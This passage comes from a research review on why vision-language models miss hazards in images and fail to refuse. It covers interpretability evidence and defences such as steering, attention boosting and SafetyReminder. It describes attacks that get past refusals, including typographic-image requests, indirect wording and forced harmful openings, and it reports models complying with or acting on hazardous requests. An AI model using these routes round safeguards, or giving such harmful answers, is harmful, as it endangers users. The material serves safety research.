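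The attention measurements are less convincing. In the refusal layers, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while visual tokens with a harmful meaning received 3.0% of the attention to the image. These shares can't be compared without knowing what fraction of the tokens was harmful in each case. In a 12-word request with two harmful words, attention spread evenly over the text would give those two about 17%.

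An intervention provides better evidence. Xiao and colleagues took the average hidden state for harmful text that Qwen3-VL-8B had refused and subtracted the average for unsafe image inputs it had answered. Adding this difference at layer 16, just before the layers that influence refusal most, raised the model's tendency to refuse much more for risky inputs than for ordinary questions.

They then trained this vector to affect ordinary questions less, without changing the model's weights. On SIUO, a joint-hazard benchmark not used in training, the share of unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't just refusing more.

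This vector is the same for every input, unlike the caption states that Xu and colleagues added to visual tokens, so it carries no information about what is dangerous in a given picture. The model usually has to get that information from the picture and the request to reply safely and helpfully. In many of these cases, the backbone must have had information about the hazard and needed only a stronger tendency to consider safety.

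### Models that reason before they answer

Writing out its reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model treats a harmful scene like harmful text, even though it could describe the picture in words and judge those words as it would any other text. The neuron study included Qwen3.5-9B and its thinking variant, which refuse harmful requests at nearly the same rate. When a neutral request came with a harmful picture, however, the thinking variant refused 50.8% of the time and the ordinary version 93.4%. For typographic images, the rates were 93.9% and 100%. Reasoning may have helped the thinking variant find a harmless interpretation or a way to comply.

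Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, tested whether a safety instruction closes the gap in refusal between text and images. They gave three reasoning models about 100 harmful requests from FigStep, as text or as typographic images, with an instruction saying that the input was harmful and that the model should refuse. The table shows the attack success rate with that instruction.

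| Model | Request as text | Request as typographic image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% |

Without the instruction, LLaVA-CoT's rates were 55.6% for text and 70.1% for images. The instruction therefore stopped every harmful answer to text but fewer than a third of those to images. This gap may be partly artificial, since LLaVA-CoT does not use its multimodal reasoning mode without an image. The other two models, which are a fairer comparison, have smaller but still substantial gaps.

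These results may not extend to stronger models, because the most capable models in the neuron study refused nearly all typographic images. The results do show that a text instruction can fail even when it names the danger. Yousaf and colleagues tried five other instructions with LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision. One told the model to transcribe the words in the image, state the full request and decide whether it could help someone cause harm. Even with the most effective of the five for each model, attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time against LLaVA-CoT and 22.9% against R1-OneVision.

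## How a hazard the model has seen fails to reach its verdict

Xiao and colleagues found that most of the unsafe replies they read from Qwen3-VL-8B responded to the dangerous element in the picture but missed what it meant for safety. Reading replies cannot show where inside the model the information about the danger was lost. In October 2026, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced where this happens for joint hazards, using pairs of inputs so similar that their hidden states differ only because of the hazard.

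### Pairs that differ only in the hazard

The benchmark SSU-Bench (for "safe + safe → unsafe") contains 117 pairs. Each pair has a safe and an unsafe version, and both versions combine an image and a request that are harmless alone. In the 57 text pairs, the versions differ by one word of the request, such as whether the user asks about walking on the platform or on the tracks. In the 60 image pairs, they differ in a small region of the image. In one of these, the request is to light the candles on a cake and gather everyone for a photo, and the unsafe image shows an oxygen tank next to the table.

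The researchers made the unsafe images with a generative editor. Because the editor also altered some pixels elsewhere, they pasted only the edited region back into the safe image. The images in each pair are therefore identical outside that region, which covers a median of 2.65% of the picture. Adding random noise to the visual tokens, instead of using a second image, changed the verdict to "safe" for only 28 of the 66 image pairs that the models judged correctly.

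An instruction before the image tells the model to act as a safety classifier and answer "Yes" if the combination is safe and "No" if it is unsafe. A pair counts as correct if the model's probability of a "safe" verdict is above 0.5 for the safe input and below 0.5 for the unsafe one. Each image pair also has a perception question about the edited detail, such as whether there is an oxygen tank next to the table.

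### Hazards identified but judged safe

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pairs judged correctly (of 57) | 43 | 39 | 28 |
| The same pairs without the image | 23 | 16 | 10 |
| Image pairs judged correctly (of 60) | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Perception question correct for both images (of 60) | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, hazard identified when asked | 19 | 30 | 12 |

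The models judged 78 unsafe images safe, and in 61 of those cases they answered the perception question correctly. In 54 of the 61, the model also correctly answered "no" for the safe image, so a habit of answering "yes" doesn't explain their correct answers.

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MSSBench, reported a similar problem in older open models. They sometimes mentioned a hazard when captioning a picture, then ignored it when judging the same scene without a caption.

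Counting correct pairs makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, since both inputs have to fall on the right side of 0.5. The probability of a "safe" verdict ranked safe and unsafe image inputs with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.83. Gemma-3 called 23 of the 60 unsafe images unsafe even without a request, so for this model many image pairs aren't really joint hazards. Leaving out such pairs shifted each layer reported below by at most one.

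### From the hazard to the final token

To find where the verdict forms, the researchers patched states from the safe input into the run on the unsafe one. In early layers, most of the information is in the visual tokens. The table gives the average recovery for image pairs over the layers before the final token holds most of the information.

| Patched positions | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
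|---|---|---|---|
| All visual tokens | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Edited region only | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Everything outside the edited region | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| As many random tokens outside the region | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The edited region holds only about 4% to 6% of the visual tokens, so it carries far more information about the hazard per token than the rest of the image, but the vision encoder spreads some of that information to other patches. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar concentration for ordinary objects. Replacing the visual tokens inside an object's outline with an average token made the models worse at classifying and locating it.

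In the middle layers, the visual tokens matter less and the text after the image (the user's request and the template markers before the answer) carries the verdict. Patching this text gave a peak recovery of 0.59 to 0.94 for image pairs. The words are the same in both inputs, so their hidden states can differ only because they have attended to different images.

Patching the final token has almost no effect until a particular layer and restores nearly the whole verdict from there on (0.91 to 0.96). Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues define this handoff layer as the first layer $h$ at which the average recovery over the $N$ correctly judged pairs exceeds one half:

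$$h^\star = \min\Big\{h : \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{i,h} > 0.5\Big\}$$

| Model | Layers | Text pairs | Image pairs | Perception question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 30 | 17 | 19 | – |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 52 | 28 | 29 | – |

In the three main models, a changed word and a changed patch of the image reach the final token within one layer of each other on average, and 153 of 160 pairs switched within one layer of their model's average. The perception question arrives at about the same depth, so the safety verdict seems to have no separate route.

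The researchers used attention knockout to find which positions the final token depends on. They blocked one type of connection at a time in about an eighth of the layers and measured how much of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained. For image pairs, they blocked all the visual tokens, not only the edited region.

| Blocked connection | Text pairs | Image pairs |
|---|---|---|
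| Final token to the changed word or the image | at least 92% | at least 92% |
| Later text to the changed word or the image | 55–70% | 24–56% |
| Final token to that later text | 18–51% | 32–73% |

The final token depends very little on direct access to the image and much more on the text in between. Blocking its access to the image in every layer at once left at least 92% of the difference. The evidence that it depends on the text is weakest for Gemma-3's image pairs, where 73% of the difference remained after its access to that text was blocked.

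A few attention heads, which move information between positions, account for much of this last step. For text pairs, blocking the 20 most influential heads removed 33% to 59% of the difference, compared with 2% to 9% for 20 random heads. Between 12 and 16 of the top 20 heads were the same for text and image pairs, while one to four would be expected by chance.

The route image information takes to the answer probably depends on the order of the input, because *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports that the answer position reads the image directly when the question comes before the image.

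### Comparison with ordinary questions about pictures

The model reaches a safety verdict in much the same way as an ordinary answer. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, Zhang and colleagues found that information passes from the image to the question in two stages. Blocking this connection in the first few layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 60%, and blocking it around layer 10 reduced it by another 21% or so for four of the six kinds of question. The early drop came mostly from blocking parts of the image outside the objects the question asked about, and the later drop from blocking the objects themselves. Information about the general scene thus seems to reach the question before the relevant detail does.

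That order suggests how a model could fail to account for a joint hazard. The question "What color is the door?" names the object to look for. A request to light the candles on the cake mentions the cake but not the oxygen tank, so the model has to infer that the tank is relevant.

Other studies also suggest that the text plays a role, though the details vary with the task. *What's in the Image?* (2024) found that much of the transfer from image to text happens in the middle layers. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) estimated that predictive information specific to vision decreases in the later layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, while information specific to language increases. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between two descriptions of a video and found that visual information entered mainly through the text of the descriptions.

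Naming an object may work differently. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues contrast their result with *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), in which the last position retrieved an object's identity from the visual tokens.

### A direction for the safety verdict

At the handoff layer, a single direction in the final token's hidden state controls the verdict. Like the refusal direction, it is a difference between two averages, in this case the average safe state minus the average unsafe state across the other correctly judged pairs. Starting within one layer of the handoff, adding this vector to the unsafe input's final token changed the verdict to "safe". At its peak, this worked as well as copying the state from the pair's own safe input. Random vectors of the same length recovered at most 5%.

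The direction from text pairs and the direction from image pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.92 in all three models, about as high as the similarity between directions from two halves of the same set. Each direction also changed the verdicts on the other kind of pair. Walking on the tracks instead of the platform and lighting candles beside an oxygen tank therefore shift the final token in nearly the same way.

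The direction also transferred to MSSBench, where the safe and dangerous photographs are not edited copies of each other. Although it was derived without data from that benchmark, it changed the models' verdicts at nearly the same layers as before and predicted them with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. This does not necessarily contradict the audit by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, whose probes transferred poorly between MSSBench and VSCBench, because those probes predicted whether a case was really unsafe, while this direction predicts the model's verdict, including its mistakes. A model that judged MSSBench scenes by their photographic style could still express its verdicts along the same direction.

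### Separating "safe" from "Yes"

Since "Yes" always meant "safe", the direction might simply encode the answer word. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tested this by inverting the instruction, so that "Yes" meant "unsafe". InternVL3 judged too few pairs correctly under the new instruction to be informative. In the other two models, adding the original direction still moved the unsafe input towards the safe verdict, which was now "No". This happened in all 65 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL and 45 of 47 for Gemma-3. Two to four layers later, the same vector pushed towards "Yes" instead. The models seem to convert the judgement into a particular word at about that point.

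Directional ablation gives a similar result. Removing the verdict direction in the five layers around the handoff left at most 28% of the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts. Removing the direction that the output layer uses to choose between "Yes" and "No" left at least 98%.

The independence from the answer word is probably not complete. The directions under the original and inverted instructions had cosine similarities $c$ of 0.67 to 0.80. Suppose that each direction is the sum of a safety part and an answer-word part at right angles to it, and that inverting the instruction reverses only the answer-word part. That part's share of the squared length is then

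$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

or about 10% to 17%. This is a rough upper estimate, because noise in the two directions also lowers their similarity. Most of the direction would still concern safety.

### Where the missed hazards drop out

There were 59 image pairs in which a model judged both images safe although it identified the hazard when asked. To see how far the hazard got, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues compared these missed hazards with the pairs the model judged correctly. With $\delta_i$ for the unsafe-minus-safe difference at some position and $\hat d$ for the average direction of that difference in the correctly judged pairs, the relative shift is

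$$m_i = \frac{\delta_i^\top \hat d}{\operatorname{mean}_{\,j\ \text{correct}}\big(\delta_j^\top \hat d\big)}$$

A value of 1 means the hazard moves the hidden states as far as it does in a typical correctly judged pair. The correctly judged pairs score below 1 in the table because the researchers excluded each pair when computing the direction used to score it.

| Position and question | Correctly judged pairs | Missed, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Missed, InternVL3-8B | Missed, Gemma-3-12B |
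|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited region, safety question | 0.55–0.62 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Text after the image, safety question | 0.89–0.92 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Text after the image, perception question | 0.93–0.94 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The hazards the model misses are represented as strongly in the visual tokens as those it catches, so neither the encoder nor the projector has lost them. In the text after the image, the missed hazards produce only 9% to 20% of the normal shift when the model judges safety, but 75% to 85% when it answers the perception question. In the safety judgment, the final token then moves only 13% to 24% as far along the verdict direction as it does in correctly judged pairs. The researchers conclude that the model loses information about the hazard between the image and the text after it.

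The 9% to 20% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the direction comes from pairs the model judged correctly and the text already carries the verdict shortly before the handoff. If the text encoded the oxygen tank but the model treated it as harmless, the shift along this direction would also be small. The perception figures use a separate direction, so they don't rule out this possibility. Applying a probe for the tank itself to the text while the model judges safety would help show whether information about the hazard never reached the text or the model misjudged it.

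Attention provides more direct evidence that information about the hazard often fails to reach the verdict. The researchers divided the share of the text's attention that went to the edited region by the region's share of the visual tokens, so 1 means the region received attention in proportion to its size. In Qwen2.5-VL, the median was 0.54 for missed hazards and 1.00 for correctly judged pairs. In InternVL3, the medians were 1.26 and 2.20. The gap in Gemma-3 (0.57 and 0.75) was small enough to be chance. The missed regions were no smaller than the others.

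In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the text also attended less to the same region of the *safe* image, where there was no hazard. Attention seems to depend more on the scene and the request than on the danger. In the birthday example, the text might attend mainly to the cake whether or not there is a tank beside the table.

### Boosting attention to the missed hazard

If too little attention is the cause, strengthening it should help. Multiplying the text's attention weights to the edited region by 16 led the models to recognise 19 of the 59 missed hazards as unsafe. Boosting the same number of random visual tokens recovered 10 hazards. The region therefore matters, but part of the gain comes from giving the image more weight in general.

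A practical repair can't rely on knowing where the hazard is. The main method instead estimates how far each visual token $v$ would push the text towards "unsafe" if the attention heads read only that token:

$$s_v = \sum_{h \in W}\big(W_O^h W_V^h x_{h,v}\big)^\top \bar d_h$$

Here $x_{h,v}$ is the token's input to the attention step in layer $h$, and the matrices $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ turn that input into what attention would add to the text. The vector $\bar d_h$ is the text's average unsafe-minus-safe direction, and $W$ covers the layers up to about the handoff. The method then multiplies the text's attention weights to the top 10% of visual tokens by 32, before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If a group of tokens originally received a share $p$ of the attention, it now receives

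$$\frac{32p}{1+31p}$$

so a share of 1% becomes about 24%.

The researchers chose the repair's settings on half of the image pairs and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They did the same for three baselines. For a fourth comparison, they boosted random tokens with the repair's settings. The table shows totals across the three models.

| Method | Pairs judged correctly (of 180) | Missed hazards recovered (of 59) |
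|---|---|---|
| No change | 66 | – |
| Steering the final token towards "unsafe" | 66 | 14 |
| Amplifying all visual tokens | 77 | 12 |
| Shifting the threshold for "unsafe" | 78 | 18 |
| Boosting random visual tokens | 74 | 14 |
| Boosting the selected visual tokens | 93 | 32 |

The threshold baseline tests a rival explanation. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of earthquake-damaged buildings, proposes that a vision-language model may distinguish damaged from sound structures well enough but require too much evidence before calling one unsafe. That may explain some of the 59 misses here, since shifting the threshold recovered 18 of them. The attention repair recovered more hazards with only slightly more new false alarms (15 of 142 safe images, compared with 12). It also raised the verdict's AUROC in every model, which a new threshold cannot do, but only by 0.01 to 0.05.

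Results from later layers also support the diagnosis. The same boost to the same tokens there recovered only one hazard, presumably because the information had already passed from the image to the text. In the earlier layers, the boost increased the text's shift for missed hazards from 9–20% to 31–39%.

However, the repair does more than restore a lost detail, because it selects tokens that push towards "unsafe" wherever they are in the picture. It recovered more hazards than boosting the edited region did (with a weaker boost in fewer layers). On MSSBench, without new tuning, it increased the number of correctly judged pairs from 107 to 137 for Qwen2.5-VL, from 72 to 187 for InternVL3 and from 191 to 290 for Gemma-3. Each model still got fewer than half of the 600 pairs right, and the number of safe images that Gemma-3 called unsafe rose from 60 to 95.

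### Beyond an explicit yes-or-no verdict

SSU-Bench is small because its pairs take a long time to build. The analysis of the route uses only the pairs that a model judged correctly, which leaves 15 image pairs for InternVL3. The researchers checked their results on 46 new text pairs, written after they had finalized the analysis. In all four models with enough correct answers to test, the handoff stayed within one layer of its earlier position.

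The explicit instruction to judge safety is a more serious limitation. Zhou and colleagues found that every model they tested performed better when told to classify a request as safe or unsafe than when it simply answered, but the instruction also made the models misjudge safe scenes as dangerous. Without that instruction, as in ordinary use, the models' text may reflect even less of a hazard.

A correct verdict doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. In *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, GPT-6 Luna, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged 88% to 96% of hazardous instructions risky when asked. When they acted as agents, they caused harm in 63% to 70% of episodes. Information lost between the image and the text can't explain those failures, unless the models stop registering the hazard once they have a task.

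Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did test ordinary answers in one experiment, where they removed the safety instruction and steered the models towards "unsafe" along the verdict direction. The share of answers with a warning rose from 44% to 63% for Qwen2.5-VL, from 42% to 60% for InternVL3 and from 53% to 82% for Gemma-3, while it was 46% to 48% with random vectors. Some of the new warnings were specific. For example, Gemma-3 called a cracked bike helmet a good choice before steering, but told the user not to wear it afterwards. These results show that the direction influences ordinary answers, but the figures combine safe and unsafe images, so it is unclear how many of the extra warnings were justified.

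A model may also use the image differently when it writes a longer answer. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the models in the tracing study. When it answered a counting question directly, it needed the image only while processing the question. But when it reasoned step by step, blocking the image during the answer lowered its accuracy, so it was still using the image as it wrote. A model that misses a hazard while processing the request might therefore detect it while writing the answer.

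No one has traced this route in the leading closed models, though their behaviour shows that their warnings depend on visible hazards. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) edited real accident footage and gave it to six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In footage from just before impact, the models' warning rates were 16 to 62 percentage points lower when the road user involved was erased than when it was recoloured. The experiment can't show where in the models the missed hazards are lost.

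### A single direction and diffuse visual refusal

A model can have a clear verdict direction and no individually important neurons, because a direction combines all the entries in a hidden state. The shared verdict direction is therefore compatible with the safety-neuron study, in which Li and colleagues found hardly any single neurons behind refusals of harmful pictures and described visual safety as diffuse.

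The visual evidence that feeds into that direction can also be diverse. A cracked helmet, an oxygen tank and an open passport look little alike, and the model may need many different features to recognise them. Those features don't have to converge until the model has combined them with the request.

The two studies also measured different behaviour. Li and colleagues asked the model for the steps of a pictured activity and recorded whether it refused, without telling it to judge safety. A model could have a compact representation of "unsafe" that determines its answer to a direct question about safety but has only a weak and scattered influence on refusal.

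Both teams examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. The visual safety directions that Li and colleagues removed came from layer 20, and the verdict also reaches the final token at layer 20. This may be a coincidence, since ordinary answers in the larger version of the model reach the final token at the same depth as verdicts. Steering along the verdict direction during Li and colleagues' neutral requests would test the connection. If refusals rose much more for harmful pictures than for harmless ones, the verdict and the refusal would share a mechanism that these models rarely use unless someone asks them to judge safety.

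## Safety signals that appear too late

Increasing attention to a missed hazard helped only in layers where the text was still drawing on the image, so information can be present in a model but arrive too late to affect the outcome. Some researchers explain failed refusals the same way, arguing that the model detects the harm only after it is already set to answer.

The safety signal could appear too late in the layers or too late in the answer. The backbone passes the input through dozens of layers before it produces the first word, and the harm may become recognisable only after the layers that determine whether the model refuses. Alternatively, the harm may become recognisable only once the model has written part of the answer. These possibilities need separate evidence because every new word passes through all the layers again.

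### A refusal score for every layer

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, looked for a delay across layers. They collected words that models often used when refusing harmful requests with images. They applied the logit lens to the final token and added any related words that ranked among the top five at some layer. The final list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal", "dangerous" and "criminal".

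The refusal score of a layer is the cosine similarity between its logits and a vector that has a 1 for every listed word and a 0 for every other word. With $R$ for the set of listed words and $z_{\ell}$ for the logits at layer $\ell$, this is

$$F_\ell = \frac{\sum_{w \in R} z_{\ell,w}}{\sqrt{|R|}\;\lVert z_\ell \rVert}$$

The score's word list includes both words for declining and words for danger, so a high score may mean that the model is about to refuse or only that it has registered a risk. *Reading Scene States* (2026), which adapts the score to follow a model across generated words as well as layers, states that it does not measure the probability of a refusal. Adding the same number to every logit changes the score but leaves the probability of every word unchanged. A layer can therefore score higher than the one before it without being closer to a refusal. Locating a peak requires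 comparing layers, which is less reliable than comparing two inputs at the same layer.

### A later and weaker peak

Jiang and colleagues compared direct harmful requests with indirect versions that often get past a model's refusals, with and without a generated picture. The indirect requests had lower scores that peaked in later layers, and the peak came later still with a picture. Inputs with later peaks also had higher attack success rates. The researchers suggest that the refusal signal is delayed because the model first has to combine the picture with the text and work out what the user is really asking.

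However, direct requests scored higher than indirect ones at every layer, even when the direct requests came with a picture, so the indirect wording seems to matter more than the picture. The late peaks were also weak, so the comparison can't show whether the models complied because the signal was late or because it was weak.

Some results suggest that the signal fades instead of arriving late. The gap in score between harmful and harmless inputs grew in the middle layers, then shrank towards the end. For FigStep's typographic images, LLaVA-1.6-7B separated harmful from harmless inputs best at layers 22 to 24 of 32. In the last layer, many harmful inputs scored lower than harmless ones.

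The detector built on this score needs no training. It uses six harmful and six harmless examples to find the range of layers where the gap is larger than in the last layer (16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6-7B), then adds up an input's scores over that range. The table shows the detector's AUROC.

| Model | XSTest, text | FigStep requests as text | FigStep requests as images | MM-SafetyBench, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
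| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 |

The detector averaged 0.922 for LLaVA across the four tests, compared with 0.798 for GradSafe, the best of the other methods in the results table. The image results probably overstate how well the score detects harm, because the harmless inputs all came from MM-Vet, whose ordinary pictures and questions look little like the harmful ones, and the six harmful examples included inputs in the style of both image benchmarks. XSTest is a harder test because its harmless requests resemble the harmful ones.

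The detector's success also complicates the timing explanation. The score is available before the model writes its first word, so the signal is too late only if earlier layers have already determined whether the model will refuse. Jiang and colleagues did not measure when this happens. Their one intervention multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.1 or 1.2, which raised refusals from 33 to 47 and 49, respectively. This strengthened the layers' effect without making it occur earlier. The requests were harmless but contained suspicious words, so all the additional refusals were errors.

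### Early safety heads and later understanding

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* that early layers determine whether a model refuses. They took 100 harmful inputs that a model had refused and disabled its attention heads one at a time. They counted a head as important if disabling it changed the main direction of the last layer's hidden states. After discarding heads that also mattered for ordinary questions about pictures, they found that the most important remaining heads were concentrated in the early layers. Disabling the top five raised the attack success rate on previously refused inputs by 59 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67 for MiniGPT-v2.

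This shows that refusal depends on a few early heads, but not that it forms there. A head in layer 3 that picks out the verb of a request would pass the test even if the refusal formed in layer 20, because the later layers depend on that head's output. The researchers also counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a garbled reply would count too.

The researchers mapped the final token's hidden states in two dimensions to find where the models encode the input's meaning. In MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless inputs were mixed in the early layers, separated around layer 15, and mixed again in deeper layers. The two groups came from different benchmarks, so some of the separation may reflect the style of the inputs. The researchers also used the logit lens to measure the share of the top five tokens at each layer that were readable words. This share began to rise steadily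 after layer 15 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-v2, and after layer 18 in Qwen-VL. They treat these as the layers where the model has encoded the input's meaning but has not yet begun to put it into words.

Other studies disagree about which layers control refusal. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that steering selected early vision layers of Qwen3-VL-4B could raise or lower refusal. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) found that instructions to be cautious moved three models towards declining to answer, and that this shift occurred mainly in late layers, but the questions they used were harmless.

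### Copying a later state back

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, called SASA, carries the later understanding back to an earlier layer. With $h_i^{(s)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ at the earlier "safety" layer and $h_i^{(f)}$ for its state at the later layer, SASA replaces the earlier state with its projection onto the later one:

$$\tilde{h}_i^{(s)} = \frac{\langle h_i^{(s)}, h_i^{(f)} \rangle}{\langle h_i^{(f)}, h_i^{(f)} \rangle}\, h_i^{(f)}$$

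In effect, SASA always copies a rescaled version of the later state back to an earlier layer and lets the model process it again. This does make the state available earlier, but only by two layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-v2 (from 15 to 13) and one in Qwen-VL (from 18 to 17).

With SASA, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate fell from 97.9% to 0.6% on MM-SafetyBench and from 95.2% to zero on FigStep. But these refusals come from a linear probe that reads the model's output logits before the model generates its first word and blocks any input it classifies as harmful, so the result doesn't show that the model itself became more willing to refuse. The same kind of probe without the projection was already at least 95% accurate on four of the six test sets. The next table gives its accuracy on the other two.

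| Model | VLGuard, probe alone | VLGuard, with projection | MM-Vet, probe alone | MM-Vet, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.2% | 94.4% | 87.5% | 96.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 86.8% | 89.4% | 69.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 82.1% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 94.7% |

The projection helps, but this may not be because it makes safety information available earlier. The researchers also tried projecting in the opposite direction, from layer 15 of LLaVA-1.5-7B to layer 17, which makes nothing available earlier. Accuracy on VLGuard still rose to 91.5%, although accuracy on MM-Vet fell to 70.7%. In Qwen-VL, projecting the state of layer 7 forward to layer 9 gave an overall accuracy of 95.7%, compared with 95.8% to 96.5% for projecting backward. Much of the benefit may therefore come from altering the hidden states in a way that suits the probe.

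Cleaner tests of timing come from research outside safety. When Nikankin and colleagues copied the later states of visual tokens back to earlier layers, the model's answers improved. As a control, they did the same with text versions of the tasks. The gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases, so extra processing alone doesn't explain the improvement.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions such as which country a pictured glacier is in, keeping only cases where the model could name the subject. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% correctly, while the language model it was built from answered 30% correctly when given the name in text. In three LLaVA-style models, probes could identify pictured objects well only from the middle layers onwards, after the early layers that retrieve facts about a named subject.

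They then inserted the outputs of those early layers, taken from the language model's run on the name, into the multimodal model. This closed 35% of the gap, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. Those outputs may contain the missing fact itself, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Copying the model's own later visual states back does isolate it, and this closed only 13% of the gap. Nikankin and colleagues also found little benefit for factual questions.

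A delay across layers may mainly affect older designs. Venhoff and colleagues' probes were accurate from the early layers on in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that, in models including Gemma-3-12B, hazards in text and in images reached the final token at about the same layer, whether they patched safe states into unsafe runs or unsafe states into safe runs.

Early recognition doesn't guarantee a refusal either. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of varying the computation each token receives, describes cases in which a probe at layer 16 clearly identified a request as harmful, but changing one later layer decision turned the refusal into a harmful answer.

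### Warnings at the end of an answer

A hazard that was hard to recognise in the picture may become easier to recognise once the model has described it in words. *SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes "delayed safety awareness", in which a model begins a harmful answer and acknowledges the harm only at the end, as in the hacking instructions that Wei and colleagues reported.

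Researchers recorded where safety-related words appeared in answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, as a fraction of each answer's length. The words clustered at the beginning and end and were rare in between. When an attack supplied a harmful opening for the answer, the words shifted towards the end. The researchers conclude that the attack temporarily suppresses the model's awareness of harm rather than removing it.

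A closing warning could also be a habit of style. If models took about 50 words to recognize harm, the warning would come halfway through a 100-word answer but a tenth of the way through a 500-word one. In *The Safety Reminder* (2025), an earlier version of the study, refusals instead moved closer to the end as the maximum answer length increased. This would fit a tendency to finish risky advice with a disclaimer, although recognition might also depend on how much harmful text the model has written.

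Tang and colleagues examined a model's hidden states using 600 paired prompts with similar text but different images, half of them harmful. The harmful and harmless inputs were easy to tell apart when the model began its answer and harder to tell apart in the middle. Contrary to what its words suggest, some sign of the harm was already in the hidden states at the first word, when a refusal would have been most useful, but the model answered anyway.

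Two studies of text models support this reading. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined 20 unsafe medical requests, of which the model refused 14. Signs of concern appeared as the model processed both the refused and the answered requests, but refusal language appeared in all 14 refusals and in none of the six harmful answers. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that successful and failed attacks differed by more than one standard deviation on a measure based on the models' logits within the first five generated tokens, which is long before a disclaimer several hundred words into an answer.

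### Interrupting the answer

The repair in *SafetyReminder* is a soft prompt, four learned vectors that the system can insert into the answer as if they were words. Every 16 tokens, the system temporarily adds the soft prompt and runs a classifier on the resulting hidden state. If the classifier detects harm, the soft prompt stays and steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise the system removes it and the answer continues. The classifier was trained only on text, which may be enough because by this point the model has put some of the harmful content into words.

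Across six tests, the average attack success rate fell from 76.1% to 5.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 50.0% to 4.7% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Scores on MM-Vet hardly changed, and LLaVA's refusal rate on that benchmark's harmless questions rose only from 2.3% to 3.7%. The user may still see the beginning of a harmful answer before the model stops.

Tang and colleagues trained the soft prompt with two objectives. One helped the classifier distinguish harmful from harmless cases by their hidden states, which is their measure of safety awareness. The other taught the model to write a refusal after a harmful opening and to continue normally after a harmless one. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate with each objective alone. The average also includes two attacks that optimise the text or the image.

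| Training of the soft prompt | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 74.9% | 58.2% | 78.4% |
| Awareness only | 74.0% | 54.3% | 74.7% |
| Refusal only | 26.9% | 20.6% | 19.7% |
| Both | 2.6% | 12.7% | 6.2% |

Restoring the model's awareness in the middle of the answer produced very few additional refusals. It should have produced many more if the model complied only because its awareness came too late. The researchers suggest that training for awareness alone can raise the classifier's score without teaching the model to write a refusal. The test isn't decisive, because a higher score may not reflect greater awareness. But teaching the model to refuse accounted for most of the improvement, which suggests that the missing step was turning awareness into a refusal.

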